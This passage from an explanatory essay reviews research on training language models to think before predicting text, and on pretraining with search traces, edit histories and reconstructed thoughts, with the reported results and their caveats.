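Thinking hardly improved predictions on average across all tokens. Predictions for most tokens didn't change, but a small share of hard tokens became much easier to predict. On a page that Zelikman and colleagues inspected, thoughts helped most where it was useful to recall something, such as which theorem applies or how a proof's next step begins. According to the argument about finished text, these are the kinds of tokens where hidden thinking should occur. But the quoted thoughts look more like recall than search. On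 a page about magnesium nitride, for example, the model wrote part of the equation for making it from magnesium and nitrogen, which made it easier to predict that the author would go on to describe heating the metal.

The trained model also did better on test questions, although it hadn't been trained on any. Its score rose from 5.9% to 10.9% on GSM8K and from 36.3% to 47.2% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions. Longer thoughts gave larger gains. Training on general web pages instead of mathematical ones raised the scores only to 8.1% and 42.6%, as you would expect if general text has fewer tokens worth thinking about.

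Each thought helps the model predict only the tokens right after it. Further on, the model has to start again from the author's text. An author who has found a lemma can keep it in mind for the rest of the page, but the model can't use an idea from an earlier thought unless the author happens to write it down.

### Long thoughts with a right-or-wrong reward

Dong, Dong and colleagues (2025) allowed much longer thoughts in their method, reinforcement pre-training. They started with a 14-billion-parameter model that could already reason at length and trained it on 4,428 competition mathematics problems with their solutions. A smaller model first picked out the tokens that were hard to predict. For each of these tokens, the large model wrote eight thoughts of up to about 8,000 tokens, each ending with a guess. A guess earned a reward of 1 if it exactly matched the start of the author's continuation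 and ended where a token ends, and 0 otherwise.

The table shows how often the model's guess was right on solutions it hadn't trained on. The easy, medium and hard tokens are those where the entropy of the direct prediction was above 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 nats, so even the easy ones are harder than most tokens in a text.

| How the model predicts | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 41.60% | 29.46% | 20.43% |
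| After reasoning, before the new training | 3.31% | 1.66% | 1.41% |
| After reasoning, after the new training | 45.11% | 33.56% | 23.75% |

The scores of around 1% to 3% are probably weak evidence about the effect of thinking. The model had learned to solve problems, but here it had to guess the next fragment of somebody else's solution, including whether the fragment began with a space. The untrained model's score varied between 3% and 6% across seven versions of the instructions.

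Training turned this into a gain of 3.3 points over direct prediction on the hard tokens. Some of the gain may come from practice on competition solutions, which would have helped a direct predictor too. Dong and colleagues trained a copy of the model to predict the same solutions in the ordinary way, but they reported only that it solved problems very badly afterwards, not how well it predicted text.

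A model can also guess right more often without having a lower loss. The reward depends only on the model's guess, so training teaches it to name the most likely token but not to estimate how likely that token is. If it put 99% of its probability on guesses that are right 23.75% of the time, its loss on hard tokens would be at least 3.5 nats. A model that spread its probability sensibly could have a much lower loss with fewer right guesses. Conversely, a thought that raises the right token's probability from 1% to 20% lowers the loss on that token by 3 nats, but it doesn't change the score if the model still gives another token 30%.

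### Rewarding a thought for the loss it saves

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, used a reward that measures the loss itself. For a thought c and the author's next token x, it is

r(c) = ln p(x | text, c) − ln p̄(x | text)

Here p is the probability the model gives x after writing the thought, and p̄ is the probability from a slowly updated average of the model's recent weights, which predicts x without writing a thought first. If a thought raises the probability of the right token from 10% to 60%, the reward is ln 6, or 1.79. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the reward is −0.69.

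On average, this reward equals the reduction in loss. Suppose authors who have written this text so far continue with token x with frequency q(x). The average reward for a given thought is then

Σₓ q(x) r(c) = [−Σₓ q(x) ln p̄(x | text)] − [−Σₓ q(x) ln p(x | text, c)]

The first bracket is the average loss without the thought, and the second is the average loss with it. The derivation relies on the model writing the thought before it sees x. Otherwise, the model could copy x into the thought and get the reward.

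In the earlier choice among four steps, suppose that a model hedges without thinking, giving each step 25%, but after thinking matches the solver that gives its favourite 70% and is right 70% of the time. The reward is ln(0.7/0.25) = 1.03 when it is right and ln(0.1/0.25) = −0.92 when it is wrong. The average is 0.446, the same as the saving over hedging. If the model gave its favourite 97% but was still right 70% of the time, the average reward would be slightly negative. Dong and colleagues' reward would average 0.7 in both cases.

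At each chosen token, the model writes 16 thoughts, and training makes those with an above-average reward more likely. This works even when every thought makes the prediction worse. In an example by Hatamizadeh and colleagues, four thoughts have rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.50 and −0.30. The last becomes more likely because it worsens the prediction least, and over many rounds the thoughts can start to improve the prediction.

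Measuring loss after a single thought understates how much thinking could improve prediction. Suppose a model is equally likely to write a thought that leads it to give the right token a probability of 90% or one that leads it to give 10%. Its average loss is 1.20 nats. If it wrote both thoughts and averaged the two probabilities, it would give the token 50%, for a loss of 0.69 nats. Hatamizadeh and colleagues prove that their average reward is never higher than the reduction in loss from averaging over all thoughts in this way.

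They also report that after training, the loss of Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, fell from 1.06 to 0.86 nats on a collection of reasoning problems and from 1.77 to 1.50 on Wikipedia articles. Both reductions are bigger than a year's worth of progress at OpenAI's fast 2026 pace, although OpenAI's models were far stronger and had less room to improve.

Hatamizadeh and colleagues attribute the lower loss to the thoughts, but they compare the trained model only with the original one. They don't give the loss of a model with ordinary further training, or of the trained model without its thoughts. The loss also fell further on Wikipedia than on reasoning problems, which is a little surprising because Wikipedia has less to work out. Part of the reason may be that thinking can help a model recall facts, but a general improvement unrelated to thinking may also have contributed.

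The comparisons they do make with ordinary training use tests in mathematics and science:

| Further training of Qwen3-1.7B | Text used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.2% |
| Ordinary prediction, same amount of text | 170 million tokens | 35.0% |
| Ordinary prediction, same computation | 6 billion tokens | 38.0% |
| Prediction with rewarded thoughts | 170 million tokens | 43.4% |

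So the method clearly improves the model's problem solving. But practice at writing out useful thoughts would help on such tests even if the model became no better at predicting human text. The same caveat applies to a direct comparison in which this method scored 42.9% and Dong and colleagues' method scored 35.7%, with both rewarding the same number of tokens.

### Later experiments

Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) repeated Dong and colleagues' test in *Reinforcement Mid-Training* and got a similar result. Direct prediction got 19.64% of hard tokens right, and prediction after thinking got 23.03%. But Qwen3-14B, a newer model of the same size, got 25.01% right without thinking. The gain from thinking was therefore smaller than the difference between the two models.

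Their own version makes three changes. It gradually shortens the thoughts, moves from easier tokens to harder ones, and adds ordinary next-token training on the rest of the text. These are its results on hard tokens:

| Starting model | Direct prediction | Thinking, full method | Thinking, no ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model Dong and colleagues used | 19.64% | 34.14% | 27.27% |
| Qwen3-14B | 25.01% | 44.64% | 29.41% |

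Qwen3-14B gains nearly 20 points, but only 4.4 without the ordinary training. Ten rounds of training on competition solutions can teach a model how such solutions are usually phrased, which would help a direct predictor too. Tian and colleagues didn't test a direct predictor with the same training, so it isn't clear how much of the gain requires thinking. The test was also small, with 200 examples split among three levels of difficulty. If each example is one token, a score for about 67 hard tokens has a standard error of 5 or 6 points.

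Gurung and Lapata (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Long-Form Story Generation*, trained a model to plan the next chapter of a book by rewarding plans that lowered the perplexity of the real chapter. Before training, the plans of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made the real chapter 0.06% harder to predict on average. A vague plan such as "the chapter is interesting" fits nearly any book, so *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) lowers the reward if the plan also makes a random chapter from a different book more likely.

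In *Likelihood scoring for continuations of mathematical text* (2026), a reasoning model thinks for as long as it needs and then writes a forecast of how a mathematical text will continue. A second model reads the forecast, and the score is the increase in its log-probability of the author's actual continuation, compared with reading a control text with the same length budget. The control rules out the possibility that any extra text would have helped as much. The score also caps each token's contribution, so one lucky guess can't dominate the result.

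### Why is the gain on hard tokens so small?

Thinking may help little because most of the remaining uncertainty has nothing to do with the mathematics. In an example from Tian and colleagues, a solution to a problem about six students leaving a row of seats stops mid-sentence after "is the". The sentence begins with "The probability p" and describes the case where nobody has to get past anyone else. The next word is "probability", a clumsy repetition that solving the problem wouldn't help anyone predict. A model trained with Dong and colleagues' method considered "number", "case" and "reciprocal" over 1,376 tokens and settled on "same". In another case, the text says "we can go over some", and the model considers "examples", "steps" and "methods". All three are good English, and thinking can't reveal which one the author chose.

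The other explanation is that the thoughts were too short, too weak or about the wrong things. The models' thoughts in Zelikman and colleagues' work were long enough for a reminder but not for a search. But length alone doesn't explain the later results, because Tian and colleagues' models did better with thoughts of about 187 tokens than Dong and colleagues' method did with 872. The models may have been too weak for the problems. If a 14-billion-parameter model can't find the key step of an olympiad proof, thinking won't help it predict that step. Dong and colleagues also found that accuracy kept rising with more training, so 23.75% wasn't the limit.

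In Hatamizadeh and colleagues' experiments, models trained with thoughts limited to 64 tokens averaged 11.5% on the tests, compared with 34.0% for the untrained model. With a limit of 2,048 tokens, the average was 42.2%, and doubling that limit added almost nothing. But models trained with the 64-token limit may have learned to write too little working on the tests, so these scores don't show how much long thoughts help with prediction.

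The 3.3-point gain fits both explanations. Perfect thinking may settle 4% of the hard tokens and not help with the rest. Or thinking could in principle settle 20% of them, but the model's thinking was poor and raised its accuracy on those only from about 20% to 37%.

To distinguish the two, researchers could measure the loss on a fixed set of hard tokens while they lengthen the thoughts and use stronger models, comparing each model with one that has the same training but predicts without thinking. If the loss with thinking levels off at about the same value for every strong model, the remaining loss probably comes from uncertainty that thought can't remove. If it keeps falling, the earlier thoughts were too weak. A plateau in only one model would be weak evidence, since that model might have reached its own limit.

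Mathematicians could provide a second check by taking up to an hour to guess the next word at each of these places. If they are right only a quarter of the time, the model's errors aren't due to poor thinking. If they are right 60% of the time, the model missed words it could have predicted.

Sorting the tokens by what determines them would also help. In the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, the definition of r determines the definition of s, but nothing determines the choice of the letter r. Good thoughts should bring the loss on the definition of s close to zero and leave the loss on the letter unchanged. If the loss stays high on tokens that the text determines, the thoughts are too weak.

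Even a clear measurement of how much thinking first helps would answer only part of the question about compressed thinking. Dong and colleagues chose tokens that a model predicts poorly without thinking first. If pretraining has already taught the model to do some of an author's thinking in one pass, the tokens that depend on that thinking are already easy to predict, and thinking first doesn't improve the predictions. So a small gain could mean that the model has compressed a lot of thinking, or that there was little to compress.

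### From one pass to thousands

If a model thinks first, its prediction no longer has to come from a single pass, because each token of thought adds another. The table shows how many consecutive layers this would give a model with 62 layers per pass, like Gemma 3 27B, and how long a brain would need for as many steps at 200 a second. The models in these experiments are smaller, and a layer does much more than one neural step, so the times are only a rough guide.

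| Length of thought | Consecutive layers | Time for as many neural steps |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens (Zelikman and colleagues) | 992 | 5 seconds |
| 187 tokens (Tian and colleagues) | 11,594 | 1 minute |
| 872 tokens (Dong and colleagues' method) | 54,064 | 4.5 minutes |
| 2,048 tokens (Hatamizadeh and colleagues' limit) | 126,976 | 11 minutes |
| 11,600 tokens | 719,200 | 1 hour |

If a model that thinks for this long needs an hour's worth of steps to find a lemma, it can write them out, and training no longer pushes it to fit them into one pass. *LoopRPT* (2026) extends reinforcement pre-training to looped models, which can also take extra steps without writing anything.

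Thinking before every token takes far too much compute. Writing 2,048 tokens before each token of a 1,000-token proof would take about 2 million tokens. Hatamizadeh and colleagues rewarded thoughts at only one randomly chosen token per document, and the 16 thoughts there could still total 32,768 tokens. A model is still under pressure to predict in one pass at every token where it doesn't think first.

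More time also doesn't make the model think as the author did. Training rewards any thought that makes the next words more likely, and often the most useful thoughts are about the text rather than its subject. In an example from Hatamizadeh and colleagues, a news story about a school ornament competition stops at "The four winning classes will", and the model thinks that the next sentence will probably add a detail, such as what the classes receive, in the same neutral tone. A reporter working from the press release would already know that detail and wouldn't think this way.

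Dong and colleagues found a similar difference when they counted typical phrases. When their model was predicting text, it used phrases for hypotheses ("probably", "something like") over two and a half times as often as the original model did when solving problems, and it talked less about breaking a problem into parts. You would expect a predictor, in Yudkowsky's sense, to think this way. The reward favours solving the problem where that is the best way to predict the next line, but elsewhere it favours guesses about layout, phrasing and what authors usually do.

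Rewarding prediction also penalizes a model whose thinking leads it to a better step than the author's. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, avoid this in their version of pretraining by having a stronger model judge the continuations. A continuation can then be rewarded without matching the original text, and the judge may even prefer it to the original. This may well produce better models, but the gains no longer measure how much thinking helps a model predict human text.

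## Does it help to train on drafts, failed attempts and reconstructed thoughts?

If finished text leaves out most of the work, developers can try to put the work back into the training data. In *Process vs. Product* (2023), the programmer Steve Newman argued that models would stay weak at complex tasks until developers did this. GPT-4's training data probably included the Sherlock Holmes stories, but nothing about how Arthur Conan Doyle came up with the plots. It included working code, but not the process of debugging it. Schools teach long multiplication as a procedure, but GPT-4 was trained mostly on finished work, and it failed to multiply 3523 by 5573 in all ten attempts.

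Newman listed three ways this view could be wrong. Researchers might find a way for models to learn from little data, as people do. Models might become able to talk themselves through a long thought process. Or they might train on so many finished works that they could write a whole textbook by some kind of deep pattern matching. This third possibility is close to the claim about compressed thinking, and Newman thought computational complexity made it unlikely.

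Newman was also fairly sceptical about models talking themselves through problems, as OpenAI's o1 and later reasoning models do. Newman's diagnosis holds up better than that forecast, because reasoning models became good at this through reinforcement learning, and Newman's two proposed remedies were trial and error and recording people at work. Pretraining text also doesn't have to show the process very often. In Tsilivis and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning could build on worked answers that made up only a quarter of the training texts.

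### Records of people at work

The largest store of process records is the version history of software, where programmers save successive states of a project as commits. Meta's researchers found that such histories helped a model predict bug fixes much more than execution traces did. But Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus (2024) point out in *Training Language Models on Synthetic Edit Sequences Improves Code Synthesis* that commits show how often programmers save their code, not how they write it or think about it. If a programmer commits only after the thirteenth test run, the history doesn't record the first twelve. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a different use of these histories, turning past changes into tasks with automatic tests, which a model has to work through itself.

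Google trained a coding tool on the individual edits its programmers made. Starting from an empty file, the tool first wrote a working skeleton and then added features one at a time, much as a person would. But Newman notes that such a tool can't learn from the five minutes a programmer spends leaning back and thinking. Similarly, keystroke records of scholarly writing can show every deleted sentence and the length of every pause, but not what the author thought during the pause or worked out on paper.

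Ross, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Student Learning with 3.8 Million Program Traces*, used records from Pencil Code, a website where students learn to program. Each record contains every version of a program that a student ran. They trained one copy of a 1-billion-parameter model on final programs only, and another on a set of whole records with the same total number of tokens. The second copy was therefore trained on fewer final programs, but it generated final programs closer to the students' own. On BLEU, which measures the overlap of short token sequences on a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.284 against 0.262 for familiar students and assignments, and 0.276 against 0.246 for new students. The advantage is small but probably real; each score has a standard error of 0.013.

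Piterbarg and colleagues made artificial edit records from finished programs. Their method deletes a random line, uses an error checker to find the lines that no longer work without it, deletes those too, and repeats this until nothing is left. Reversing the deletions gives a series of insertions that builds the program. Training on these insertions raised a 150-million-parameter model's score on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, from 9.1% to 12.8%, and a 400-million-parameter model's score from 11.3% to 13.4%. Both gains are within the margin of error, though the models also improved on a second test. The insertions contain no mistakes and no reasoning, so any benefit must come from writing the program in a different order and in smaller pieces.

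### Learning from failed attempts

Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, compared training on solutions with training on the search that led to them. They used the game Countdown, in which the player has to combine four numbers to reach a target. With 74, 24, 36 and 44, you can reach 18 like this:

74 + 24 = 98, 36 + 44 = 80, 98 − 80 = 18

Gandhi and colleagues trained a 250-million-parameter transformer on 500,000 traces from simple search programs. The traces list the combinations the programs tried, including dead ends and returns to earlier positions, and only 57% of them (about 285,000) reach the target. A second transformer of the same size was trained on 500,000 correct solutions without search. The first model solved 51.27% of new problems and the second 25.73%, although the first was trained on fewer correct solutions.

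The model trained on solutions has to search before it writes the first step. With six pairs of numbers and four operations, there are up to 24 possible first steps, and if the model spreads its probability evenly over all 24, its loss on that step is ln 24, or 3.18 nats. In a trace, the first step can be bad, because the model can then work out the result, compare it with the target and go back if necessary. Each of these takes only a small calculation or a look at an earlier line.

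But the comparison allowed the trace model much more computation, since it could write up to 4,096 tokens and a solution takes only a few lines. In *To Backtrack or Not to Backtrack*, Qin, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues (2025) gave the solutions-only model enough independent attempts to match the trace model's computation, and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The solutions-only model then did better on Countdown, but the trace model did better on hard Sudoku puzzles.

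Repeated attempts work well for a model that spreads its probability over several answers. If each attempt has a 5% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of 64 is right is 96%. But you need an easy way to recognize the right one, which is available for Countdown and Sudoku but not for essays.

Qin and colleagues also found that the trace model copied the search program's weaknesses, tending to make many mistakes on the same Countdown problems as the program. Larger solutions-only models did better than small ones, but larger trace models did not, because even a small one nearly matched the program it was imitating. Leaving one intermediate step out of the traces brought the trace model up to about the level of the solutions-only model, so it could apparently do that step without writing it down. Reinforcement learning raised the original trace model's score to nearly 70%, well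 above the search program's 57%. It also improved the solutions-only model's first attempts, but made its attempts so similar that further ones helped less. Failed attempts therefore seem more useful as a starting point for reinforcement learning than as something to imitate exactly.

### Inferring the thought behind a text

Nobody recorded the search behind most existing writing, so researchers have asked models to reconstruct it. Ruan, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts*, treat a piece of text X as the compressed result of a hidden thought Z:

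p(Z, X) = p(Z) p(X | Z)

Here p(Z) is the probability of having the thought at this point in the document, and p(X | Z) is the probability of writing X after having it. An ordinary language model only ever sees X, so it has to allow for every thought that might have led there. Ruan and colleagues write a plausible thought into the training text and improve the thoughts in rounds:

1. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, reads a sample of web pages in chunks of about eight sentences. For each chunk, it writes down the background knowledge and reasoning that the page leaves out.
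2. A smaller model trains on these pages. In some examples the thought comes before its chunk, which teaches the model to think and then write. In others it comes after, which teaches the model to infer a thought from the text. Call the probabilities it learns for this second task q(Z | X).
3. The model infers four thoughts for each chunk of a larger collection and keeps one at random, with chances proportional to the weight w = p(Z) p(X | Z) / q(Z | X).
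4. A new model trains on the collection with the chosen thoughts, and the process returns to step 3.

This is a form of expectation–maximization, a standard method in statistics for data with missing parts. The weight favours thoughts that are likely beforehand and make the text easy to predict, and it marks down thoughts that are too obvious from the text. With invented numbers, two thoughts about a proof that is about to use Lemma 7 might compare like this:

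| Thought | Probability beforehand | Probability of the text after it | Probability of inferring it from the text | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Now comes Lemma 7" | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
| "The error needs a bound, and Lemma 7 gives one" | 0.01 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

A thought that announces the lemma makes the text easier to predict, but the model is 20 times as likely to keep the thought that gives a reason.

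In their first experiment, Ruan and colleagues used only GPT-4o-mini's thoughts, without any further rounds. They continued the training of TinyLlama for 8 billion tokens on several versions of mathematical web pages:

| Training text | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Original pages, repeated many times | 5.7% | 5.8% |
| Fresh pages, without repetition | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Pages rewritten to include reasoning | 19.4% | 21.1% |
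| Pages with inferred thoughts | 25.4% | 33.6% |
| Inferred thoughts mixed with unrelated pages | 22.4% | 20.2% |

In the last row, the thoughts no longer stood next to the text they explained. Most of the benefit on MATH remained, so the model probably gained there mainly from reading a stronger model's reasoning. Keeping each thought with its text mattered much more on GSM8K.

The model first trained on 240 million tokens of pages with GPT-4o-mini's thoughts. It then trained on thoughts it had inferred itself, so a stronger teacher can't explain the later gains. Its MATH score rose for three rounds, and it beat models that had trained on the original pages for just as long. Choosing from more candidate thoughts improved the results further. But its GSM8K scores fell over the rounds unless it got extra training on similar problems, perhaps because training on so much mathematical text had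 made it worse at ordinary language.

### Thoughts at the end or in the middle

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Augmented Pre-training*, used a simpler method on a larger scale. They had an existing model write an expert's thoughts about each document and added them at the end. An 8-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 100 billion tokens of this material scored 50.1% on GSM8K and 21.8% on MATH. A model trained on 100 billion tokens of plain documents scored 19.2% and 9.1%, although those tokens covered about three times as many documents.

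The thoughts come after the document, so they can't help the model predict it. The model still has to predict every line of a proof from the earlier lines alone. It does gain practice at explaining, which is useful on tests where it can write out its reasoning.

Inserting the thoughts between parts of the document does help the model. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) split web pages at up to 32 places and had Llama 3.1 8B write a passage at each split connecting the text before it to the text after it. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on a mixture of these long documents and the original pages, and tested it on web pages without inserted thoughts. Its loss was about 3.34 nats, compared with 3.55 for the best model trained on the original pages alone. They estimate that ordinary training would need 1.8 times as much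 real text to do as well.

Two thirds of that improvement doesn't require any reasoning, since the loss fell to 3.41 when Llama only rephrased each page 32 times. Kim and colleagues also found that the longer documents let them train for about five times as many steps before the model overfitted, which accounts for some of the remaining difference. Using a stronger model to write the additions may also have helped, but a student model five times as large benefited even more, which you wouldn't expect if the small one had merely been catching up with its teacher.

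### Explaining a result is easier than finding it

Wang and colleagues give "890" as an example of a token that is hard to learn directly, because it is the answer to a problem that takes polynomial division and some facts about divisors. One such problem is to find the largest whole number n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. If you know that n is 890, you can see that n + 10 is 900 and look for why 900 matters. Dividing n³ + 100 by n + 10 leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 must divide 900 and can't be larger than 900. If you don't know the answer, you have to think of doing the division without that clue.

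Likewise, an author who has only the preceding text may have to try many lemmas, while someone who can see the published proof only has to work out how the text leads to the right one. Seeing the finished text lets a fairly weak model write useful thoughts about texts it could never have produced. In Zelikman and colleagues' work, by contrast, the model has to write its thought before it sees the next token.

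However, the model may produce a rationalization, a plausible path to the result that the author never took. For example, the programmer of the function that averages temperatures added `-sig` after two failed runs showed that the log began with an invisible marker. A model that sees only the finished code might write, "The log may begin with an invisible marker, so I'll allow for that." The reasoning is sound, but it replaces trial and error with foresight. Worse, the model might state as fact that the log has a marker. A model trained on many such thoughts could learn to assert things it has had no chance to find out.

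Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding by Reconstruction*, show how much a reconstruction can leave out. They had a model invent the planning behind 300,000 software projects while it could see the finished code. Whenever the invented programmer writes a file, the record contains the real final version, so every file is right the first time. They also revised the thoughts, keeping a revision if it made the real code easier to predict:

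z* = the thought z that maximizes log p(x | z)

Unlike Ruan and colleagues' weight, this formula doesn't account for how likely anyone would be to have the thought beforehand. Taken literally, it would give the best score to a thought that recites the code. The benefit was also modest. Training on the revised records instead of the plain projects raised Llama-3-8B's HumanEval score from 34.8% to 37.2%, which is four more problems out of 164, and lowered its GSM8K score by one point.

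An experiment with Countdown suggests that reconstructed thoughts can be unnatural for a model. *Learning to Better Search with Language Models via Guided Reinforced Self-Training* (2024) reports that a model trained on search traces found solutions more often when it was given the first steps of a correct one. But the more steps it was given, the higher the loss on the successful traces, which means the model would have been less likely to write those searches by itself.

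A rationalization can still be good training material, because a model can learn the method from a valid derivation of 890 whether or not anyone found the answer that way. But the model can't learn from it what to do after a failed attempt, because the derivation doesn't include any.

### Less to compress at each token

When a text includes the thinking behind it, each token follows more closely from earlier ones, so the model has less to work out in any one pass. In Countdown, the choice among 24 first steps becomes a long series of small calculations and comparisons. The argument that prediction forces a model to compress hours of thought is much weaker for such text, because the model can learn the author's steps one at a time.

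This only works if the added thoughts really proceed in small steps. The model has to predict the thought as well as the text, so the total loss is

−ln p(Z, X) = −ln p(Z) − ln p(X | Z)

In the example with Lemma 7, the bare announcement reduces the loss on the text to 0.11 nats, but the loss on the announcement is 6.91 nats. The hard prediction has only moved from the proof into the thought. The loss on the thought that gives a reason is 4.61 nats, and its first half, that the error needs a bound, may follow from the preceding lines. A longer thought could divide the rest into still easier steps.

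Training a model on every step can also make it worse at solving problems without writing the steps out. Qin and colleagues suspected that full traces had made their model less likely to work anything out internally, and it did better when they left a step out of the traces. In this small case, omitting work led a model to do more in one pass, as the original argument predicts. But the omitted work was only one step of arithmetic, far less than hours of thinking.

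Kim and colleagues' results suggest that written thoughts can also help with compression. After training on a mixture of pages with and without thoughts, their model got better at predicting ordinary pages, which had no thoughts for it to read. It may have learned some connections from the written steps and then used them directly, much as Deng and colleagues' models learned to multiply while the researchers gradually removed the working. To test this, researchers could check whether the loss fell most at the tokens that the inserted thoughts explained.
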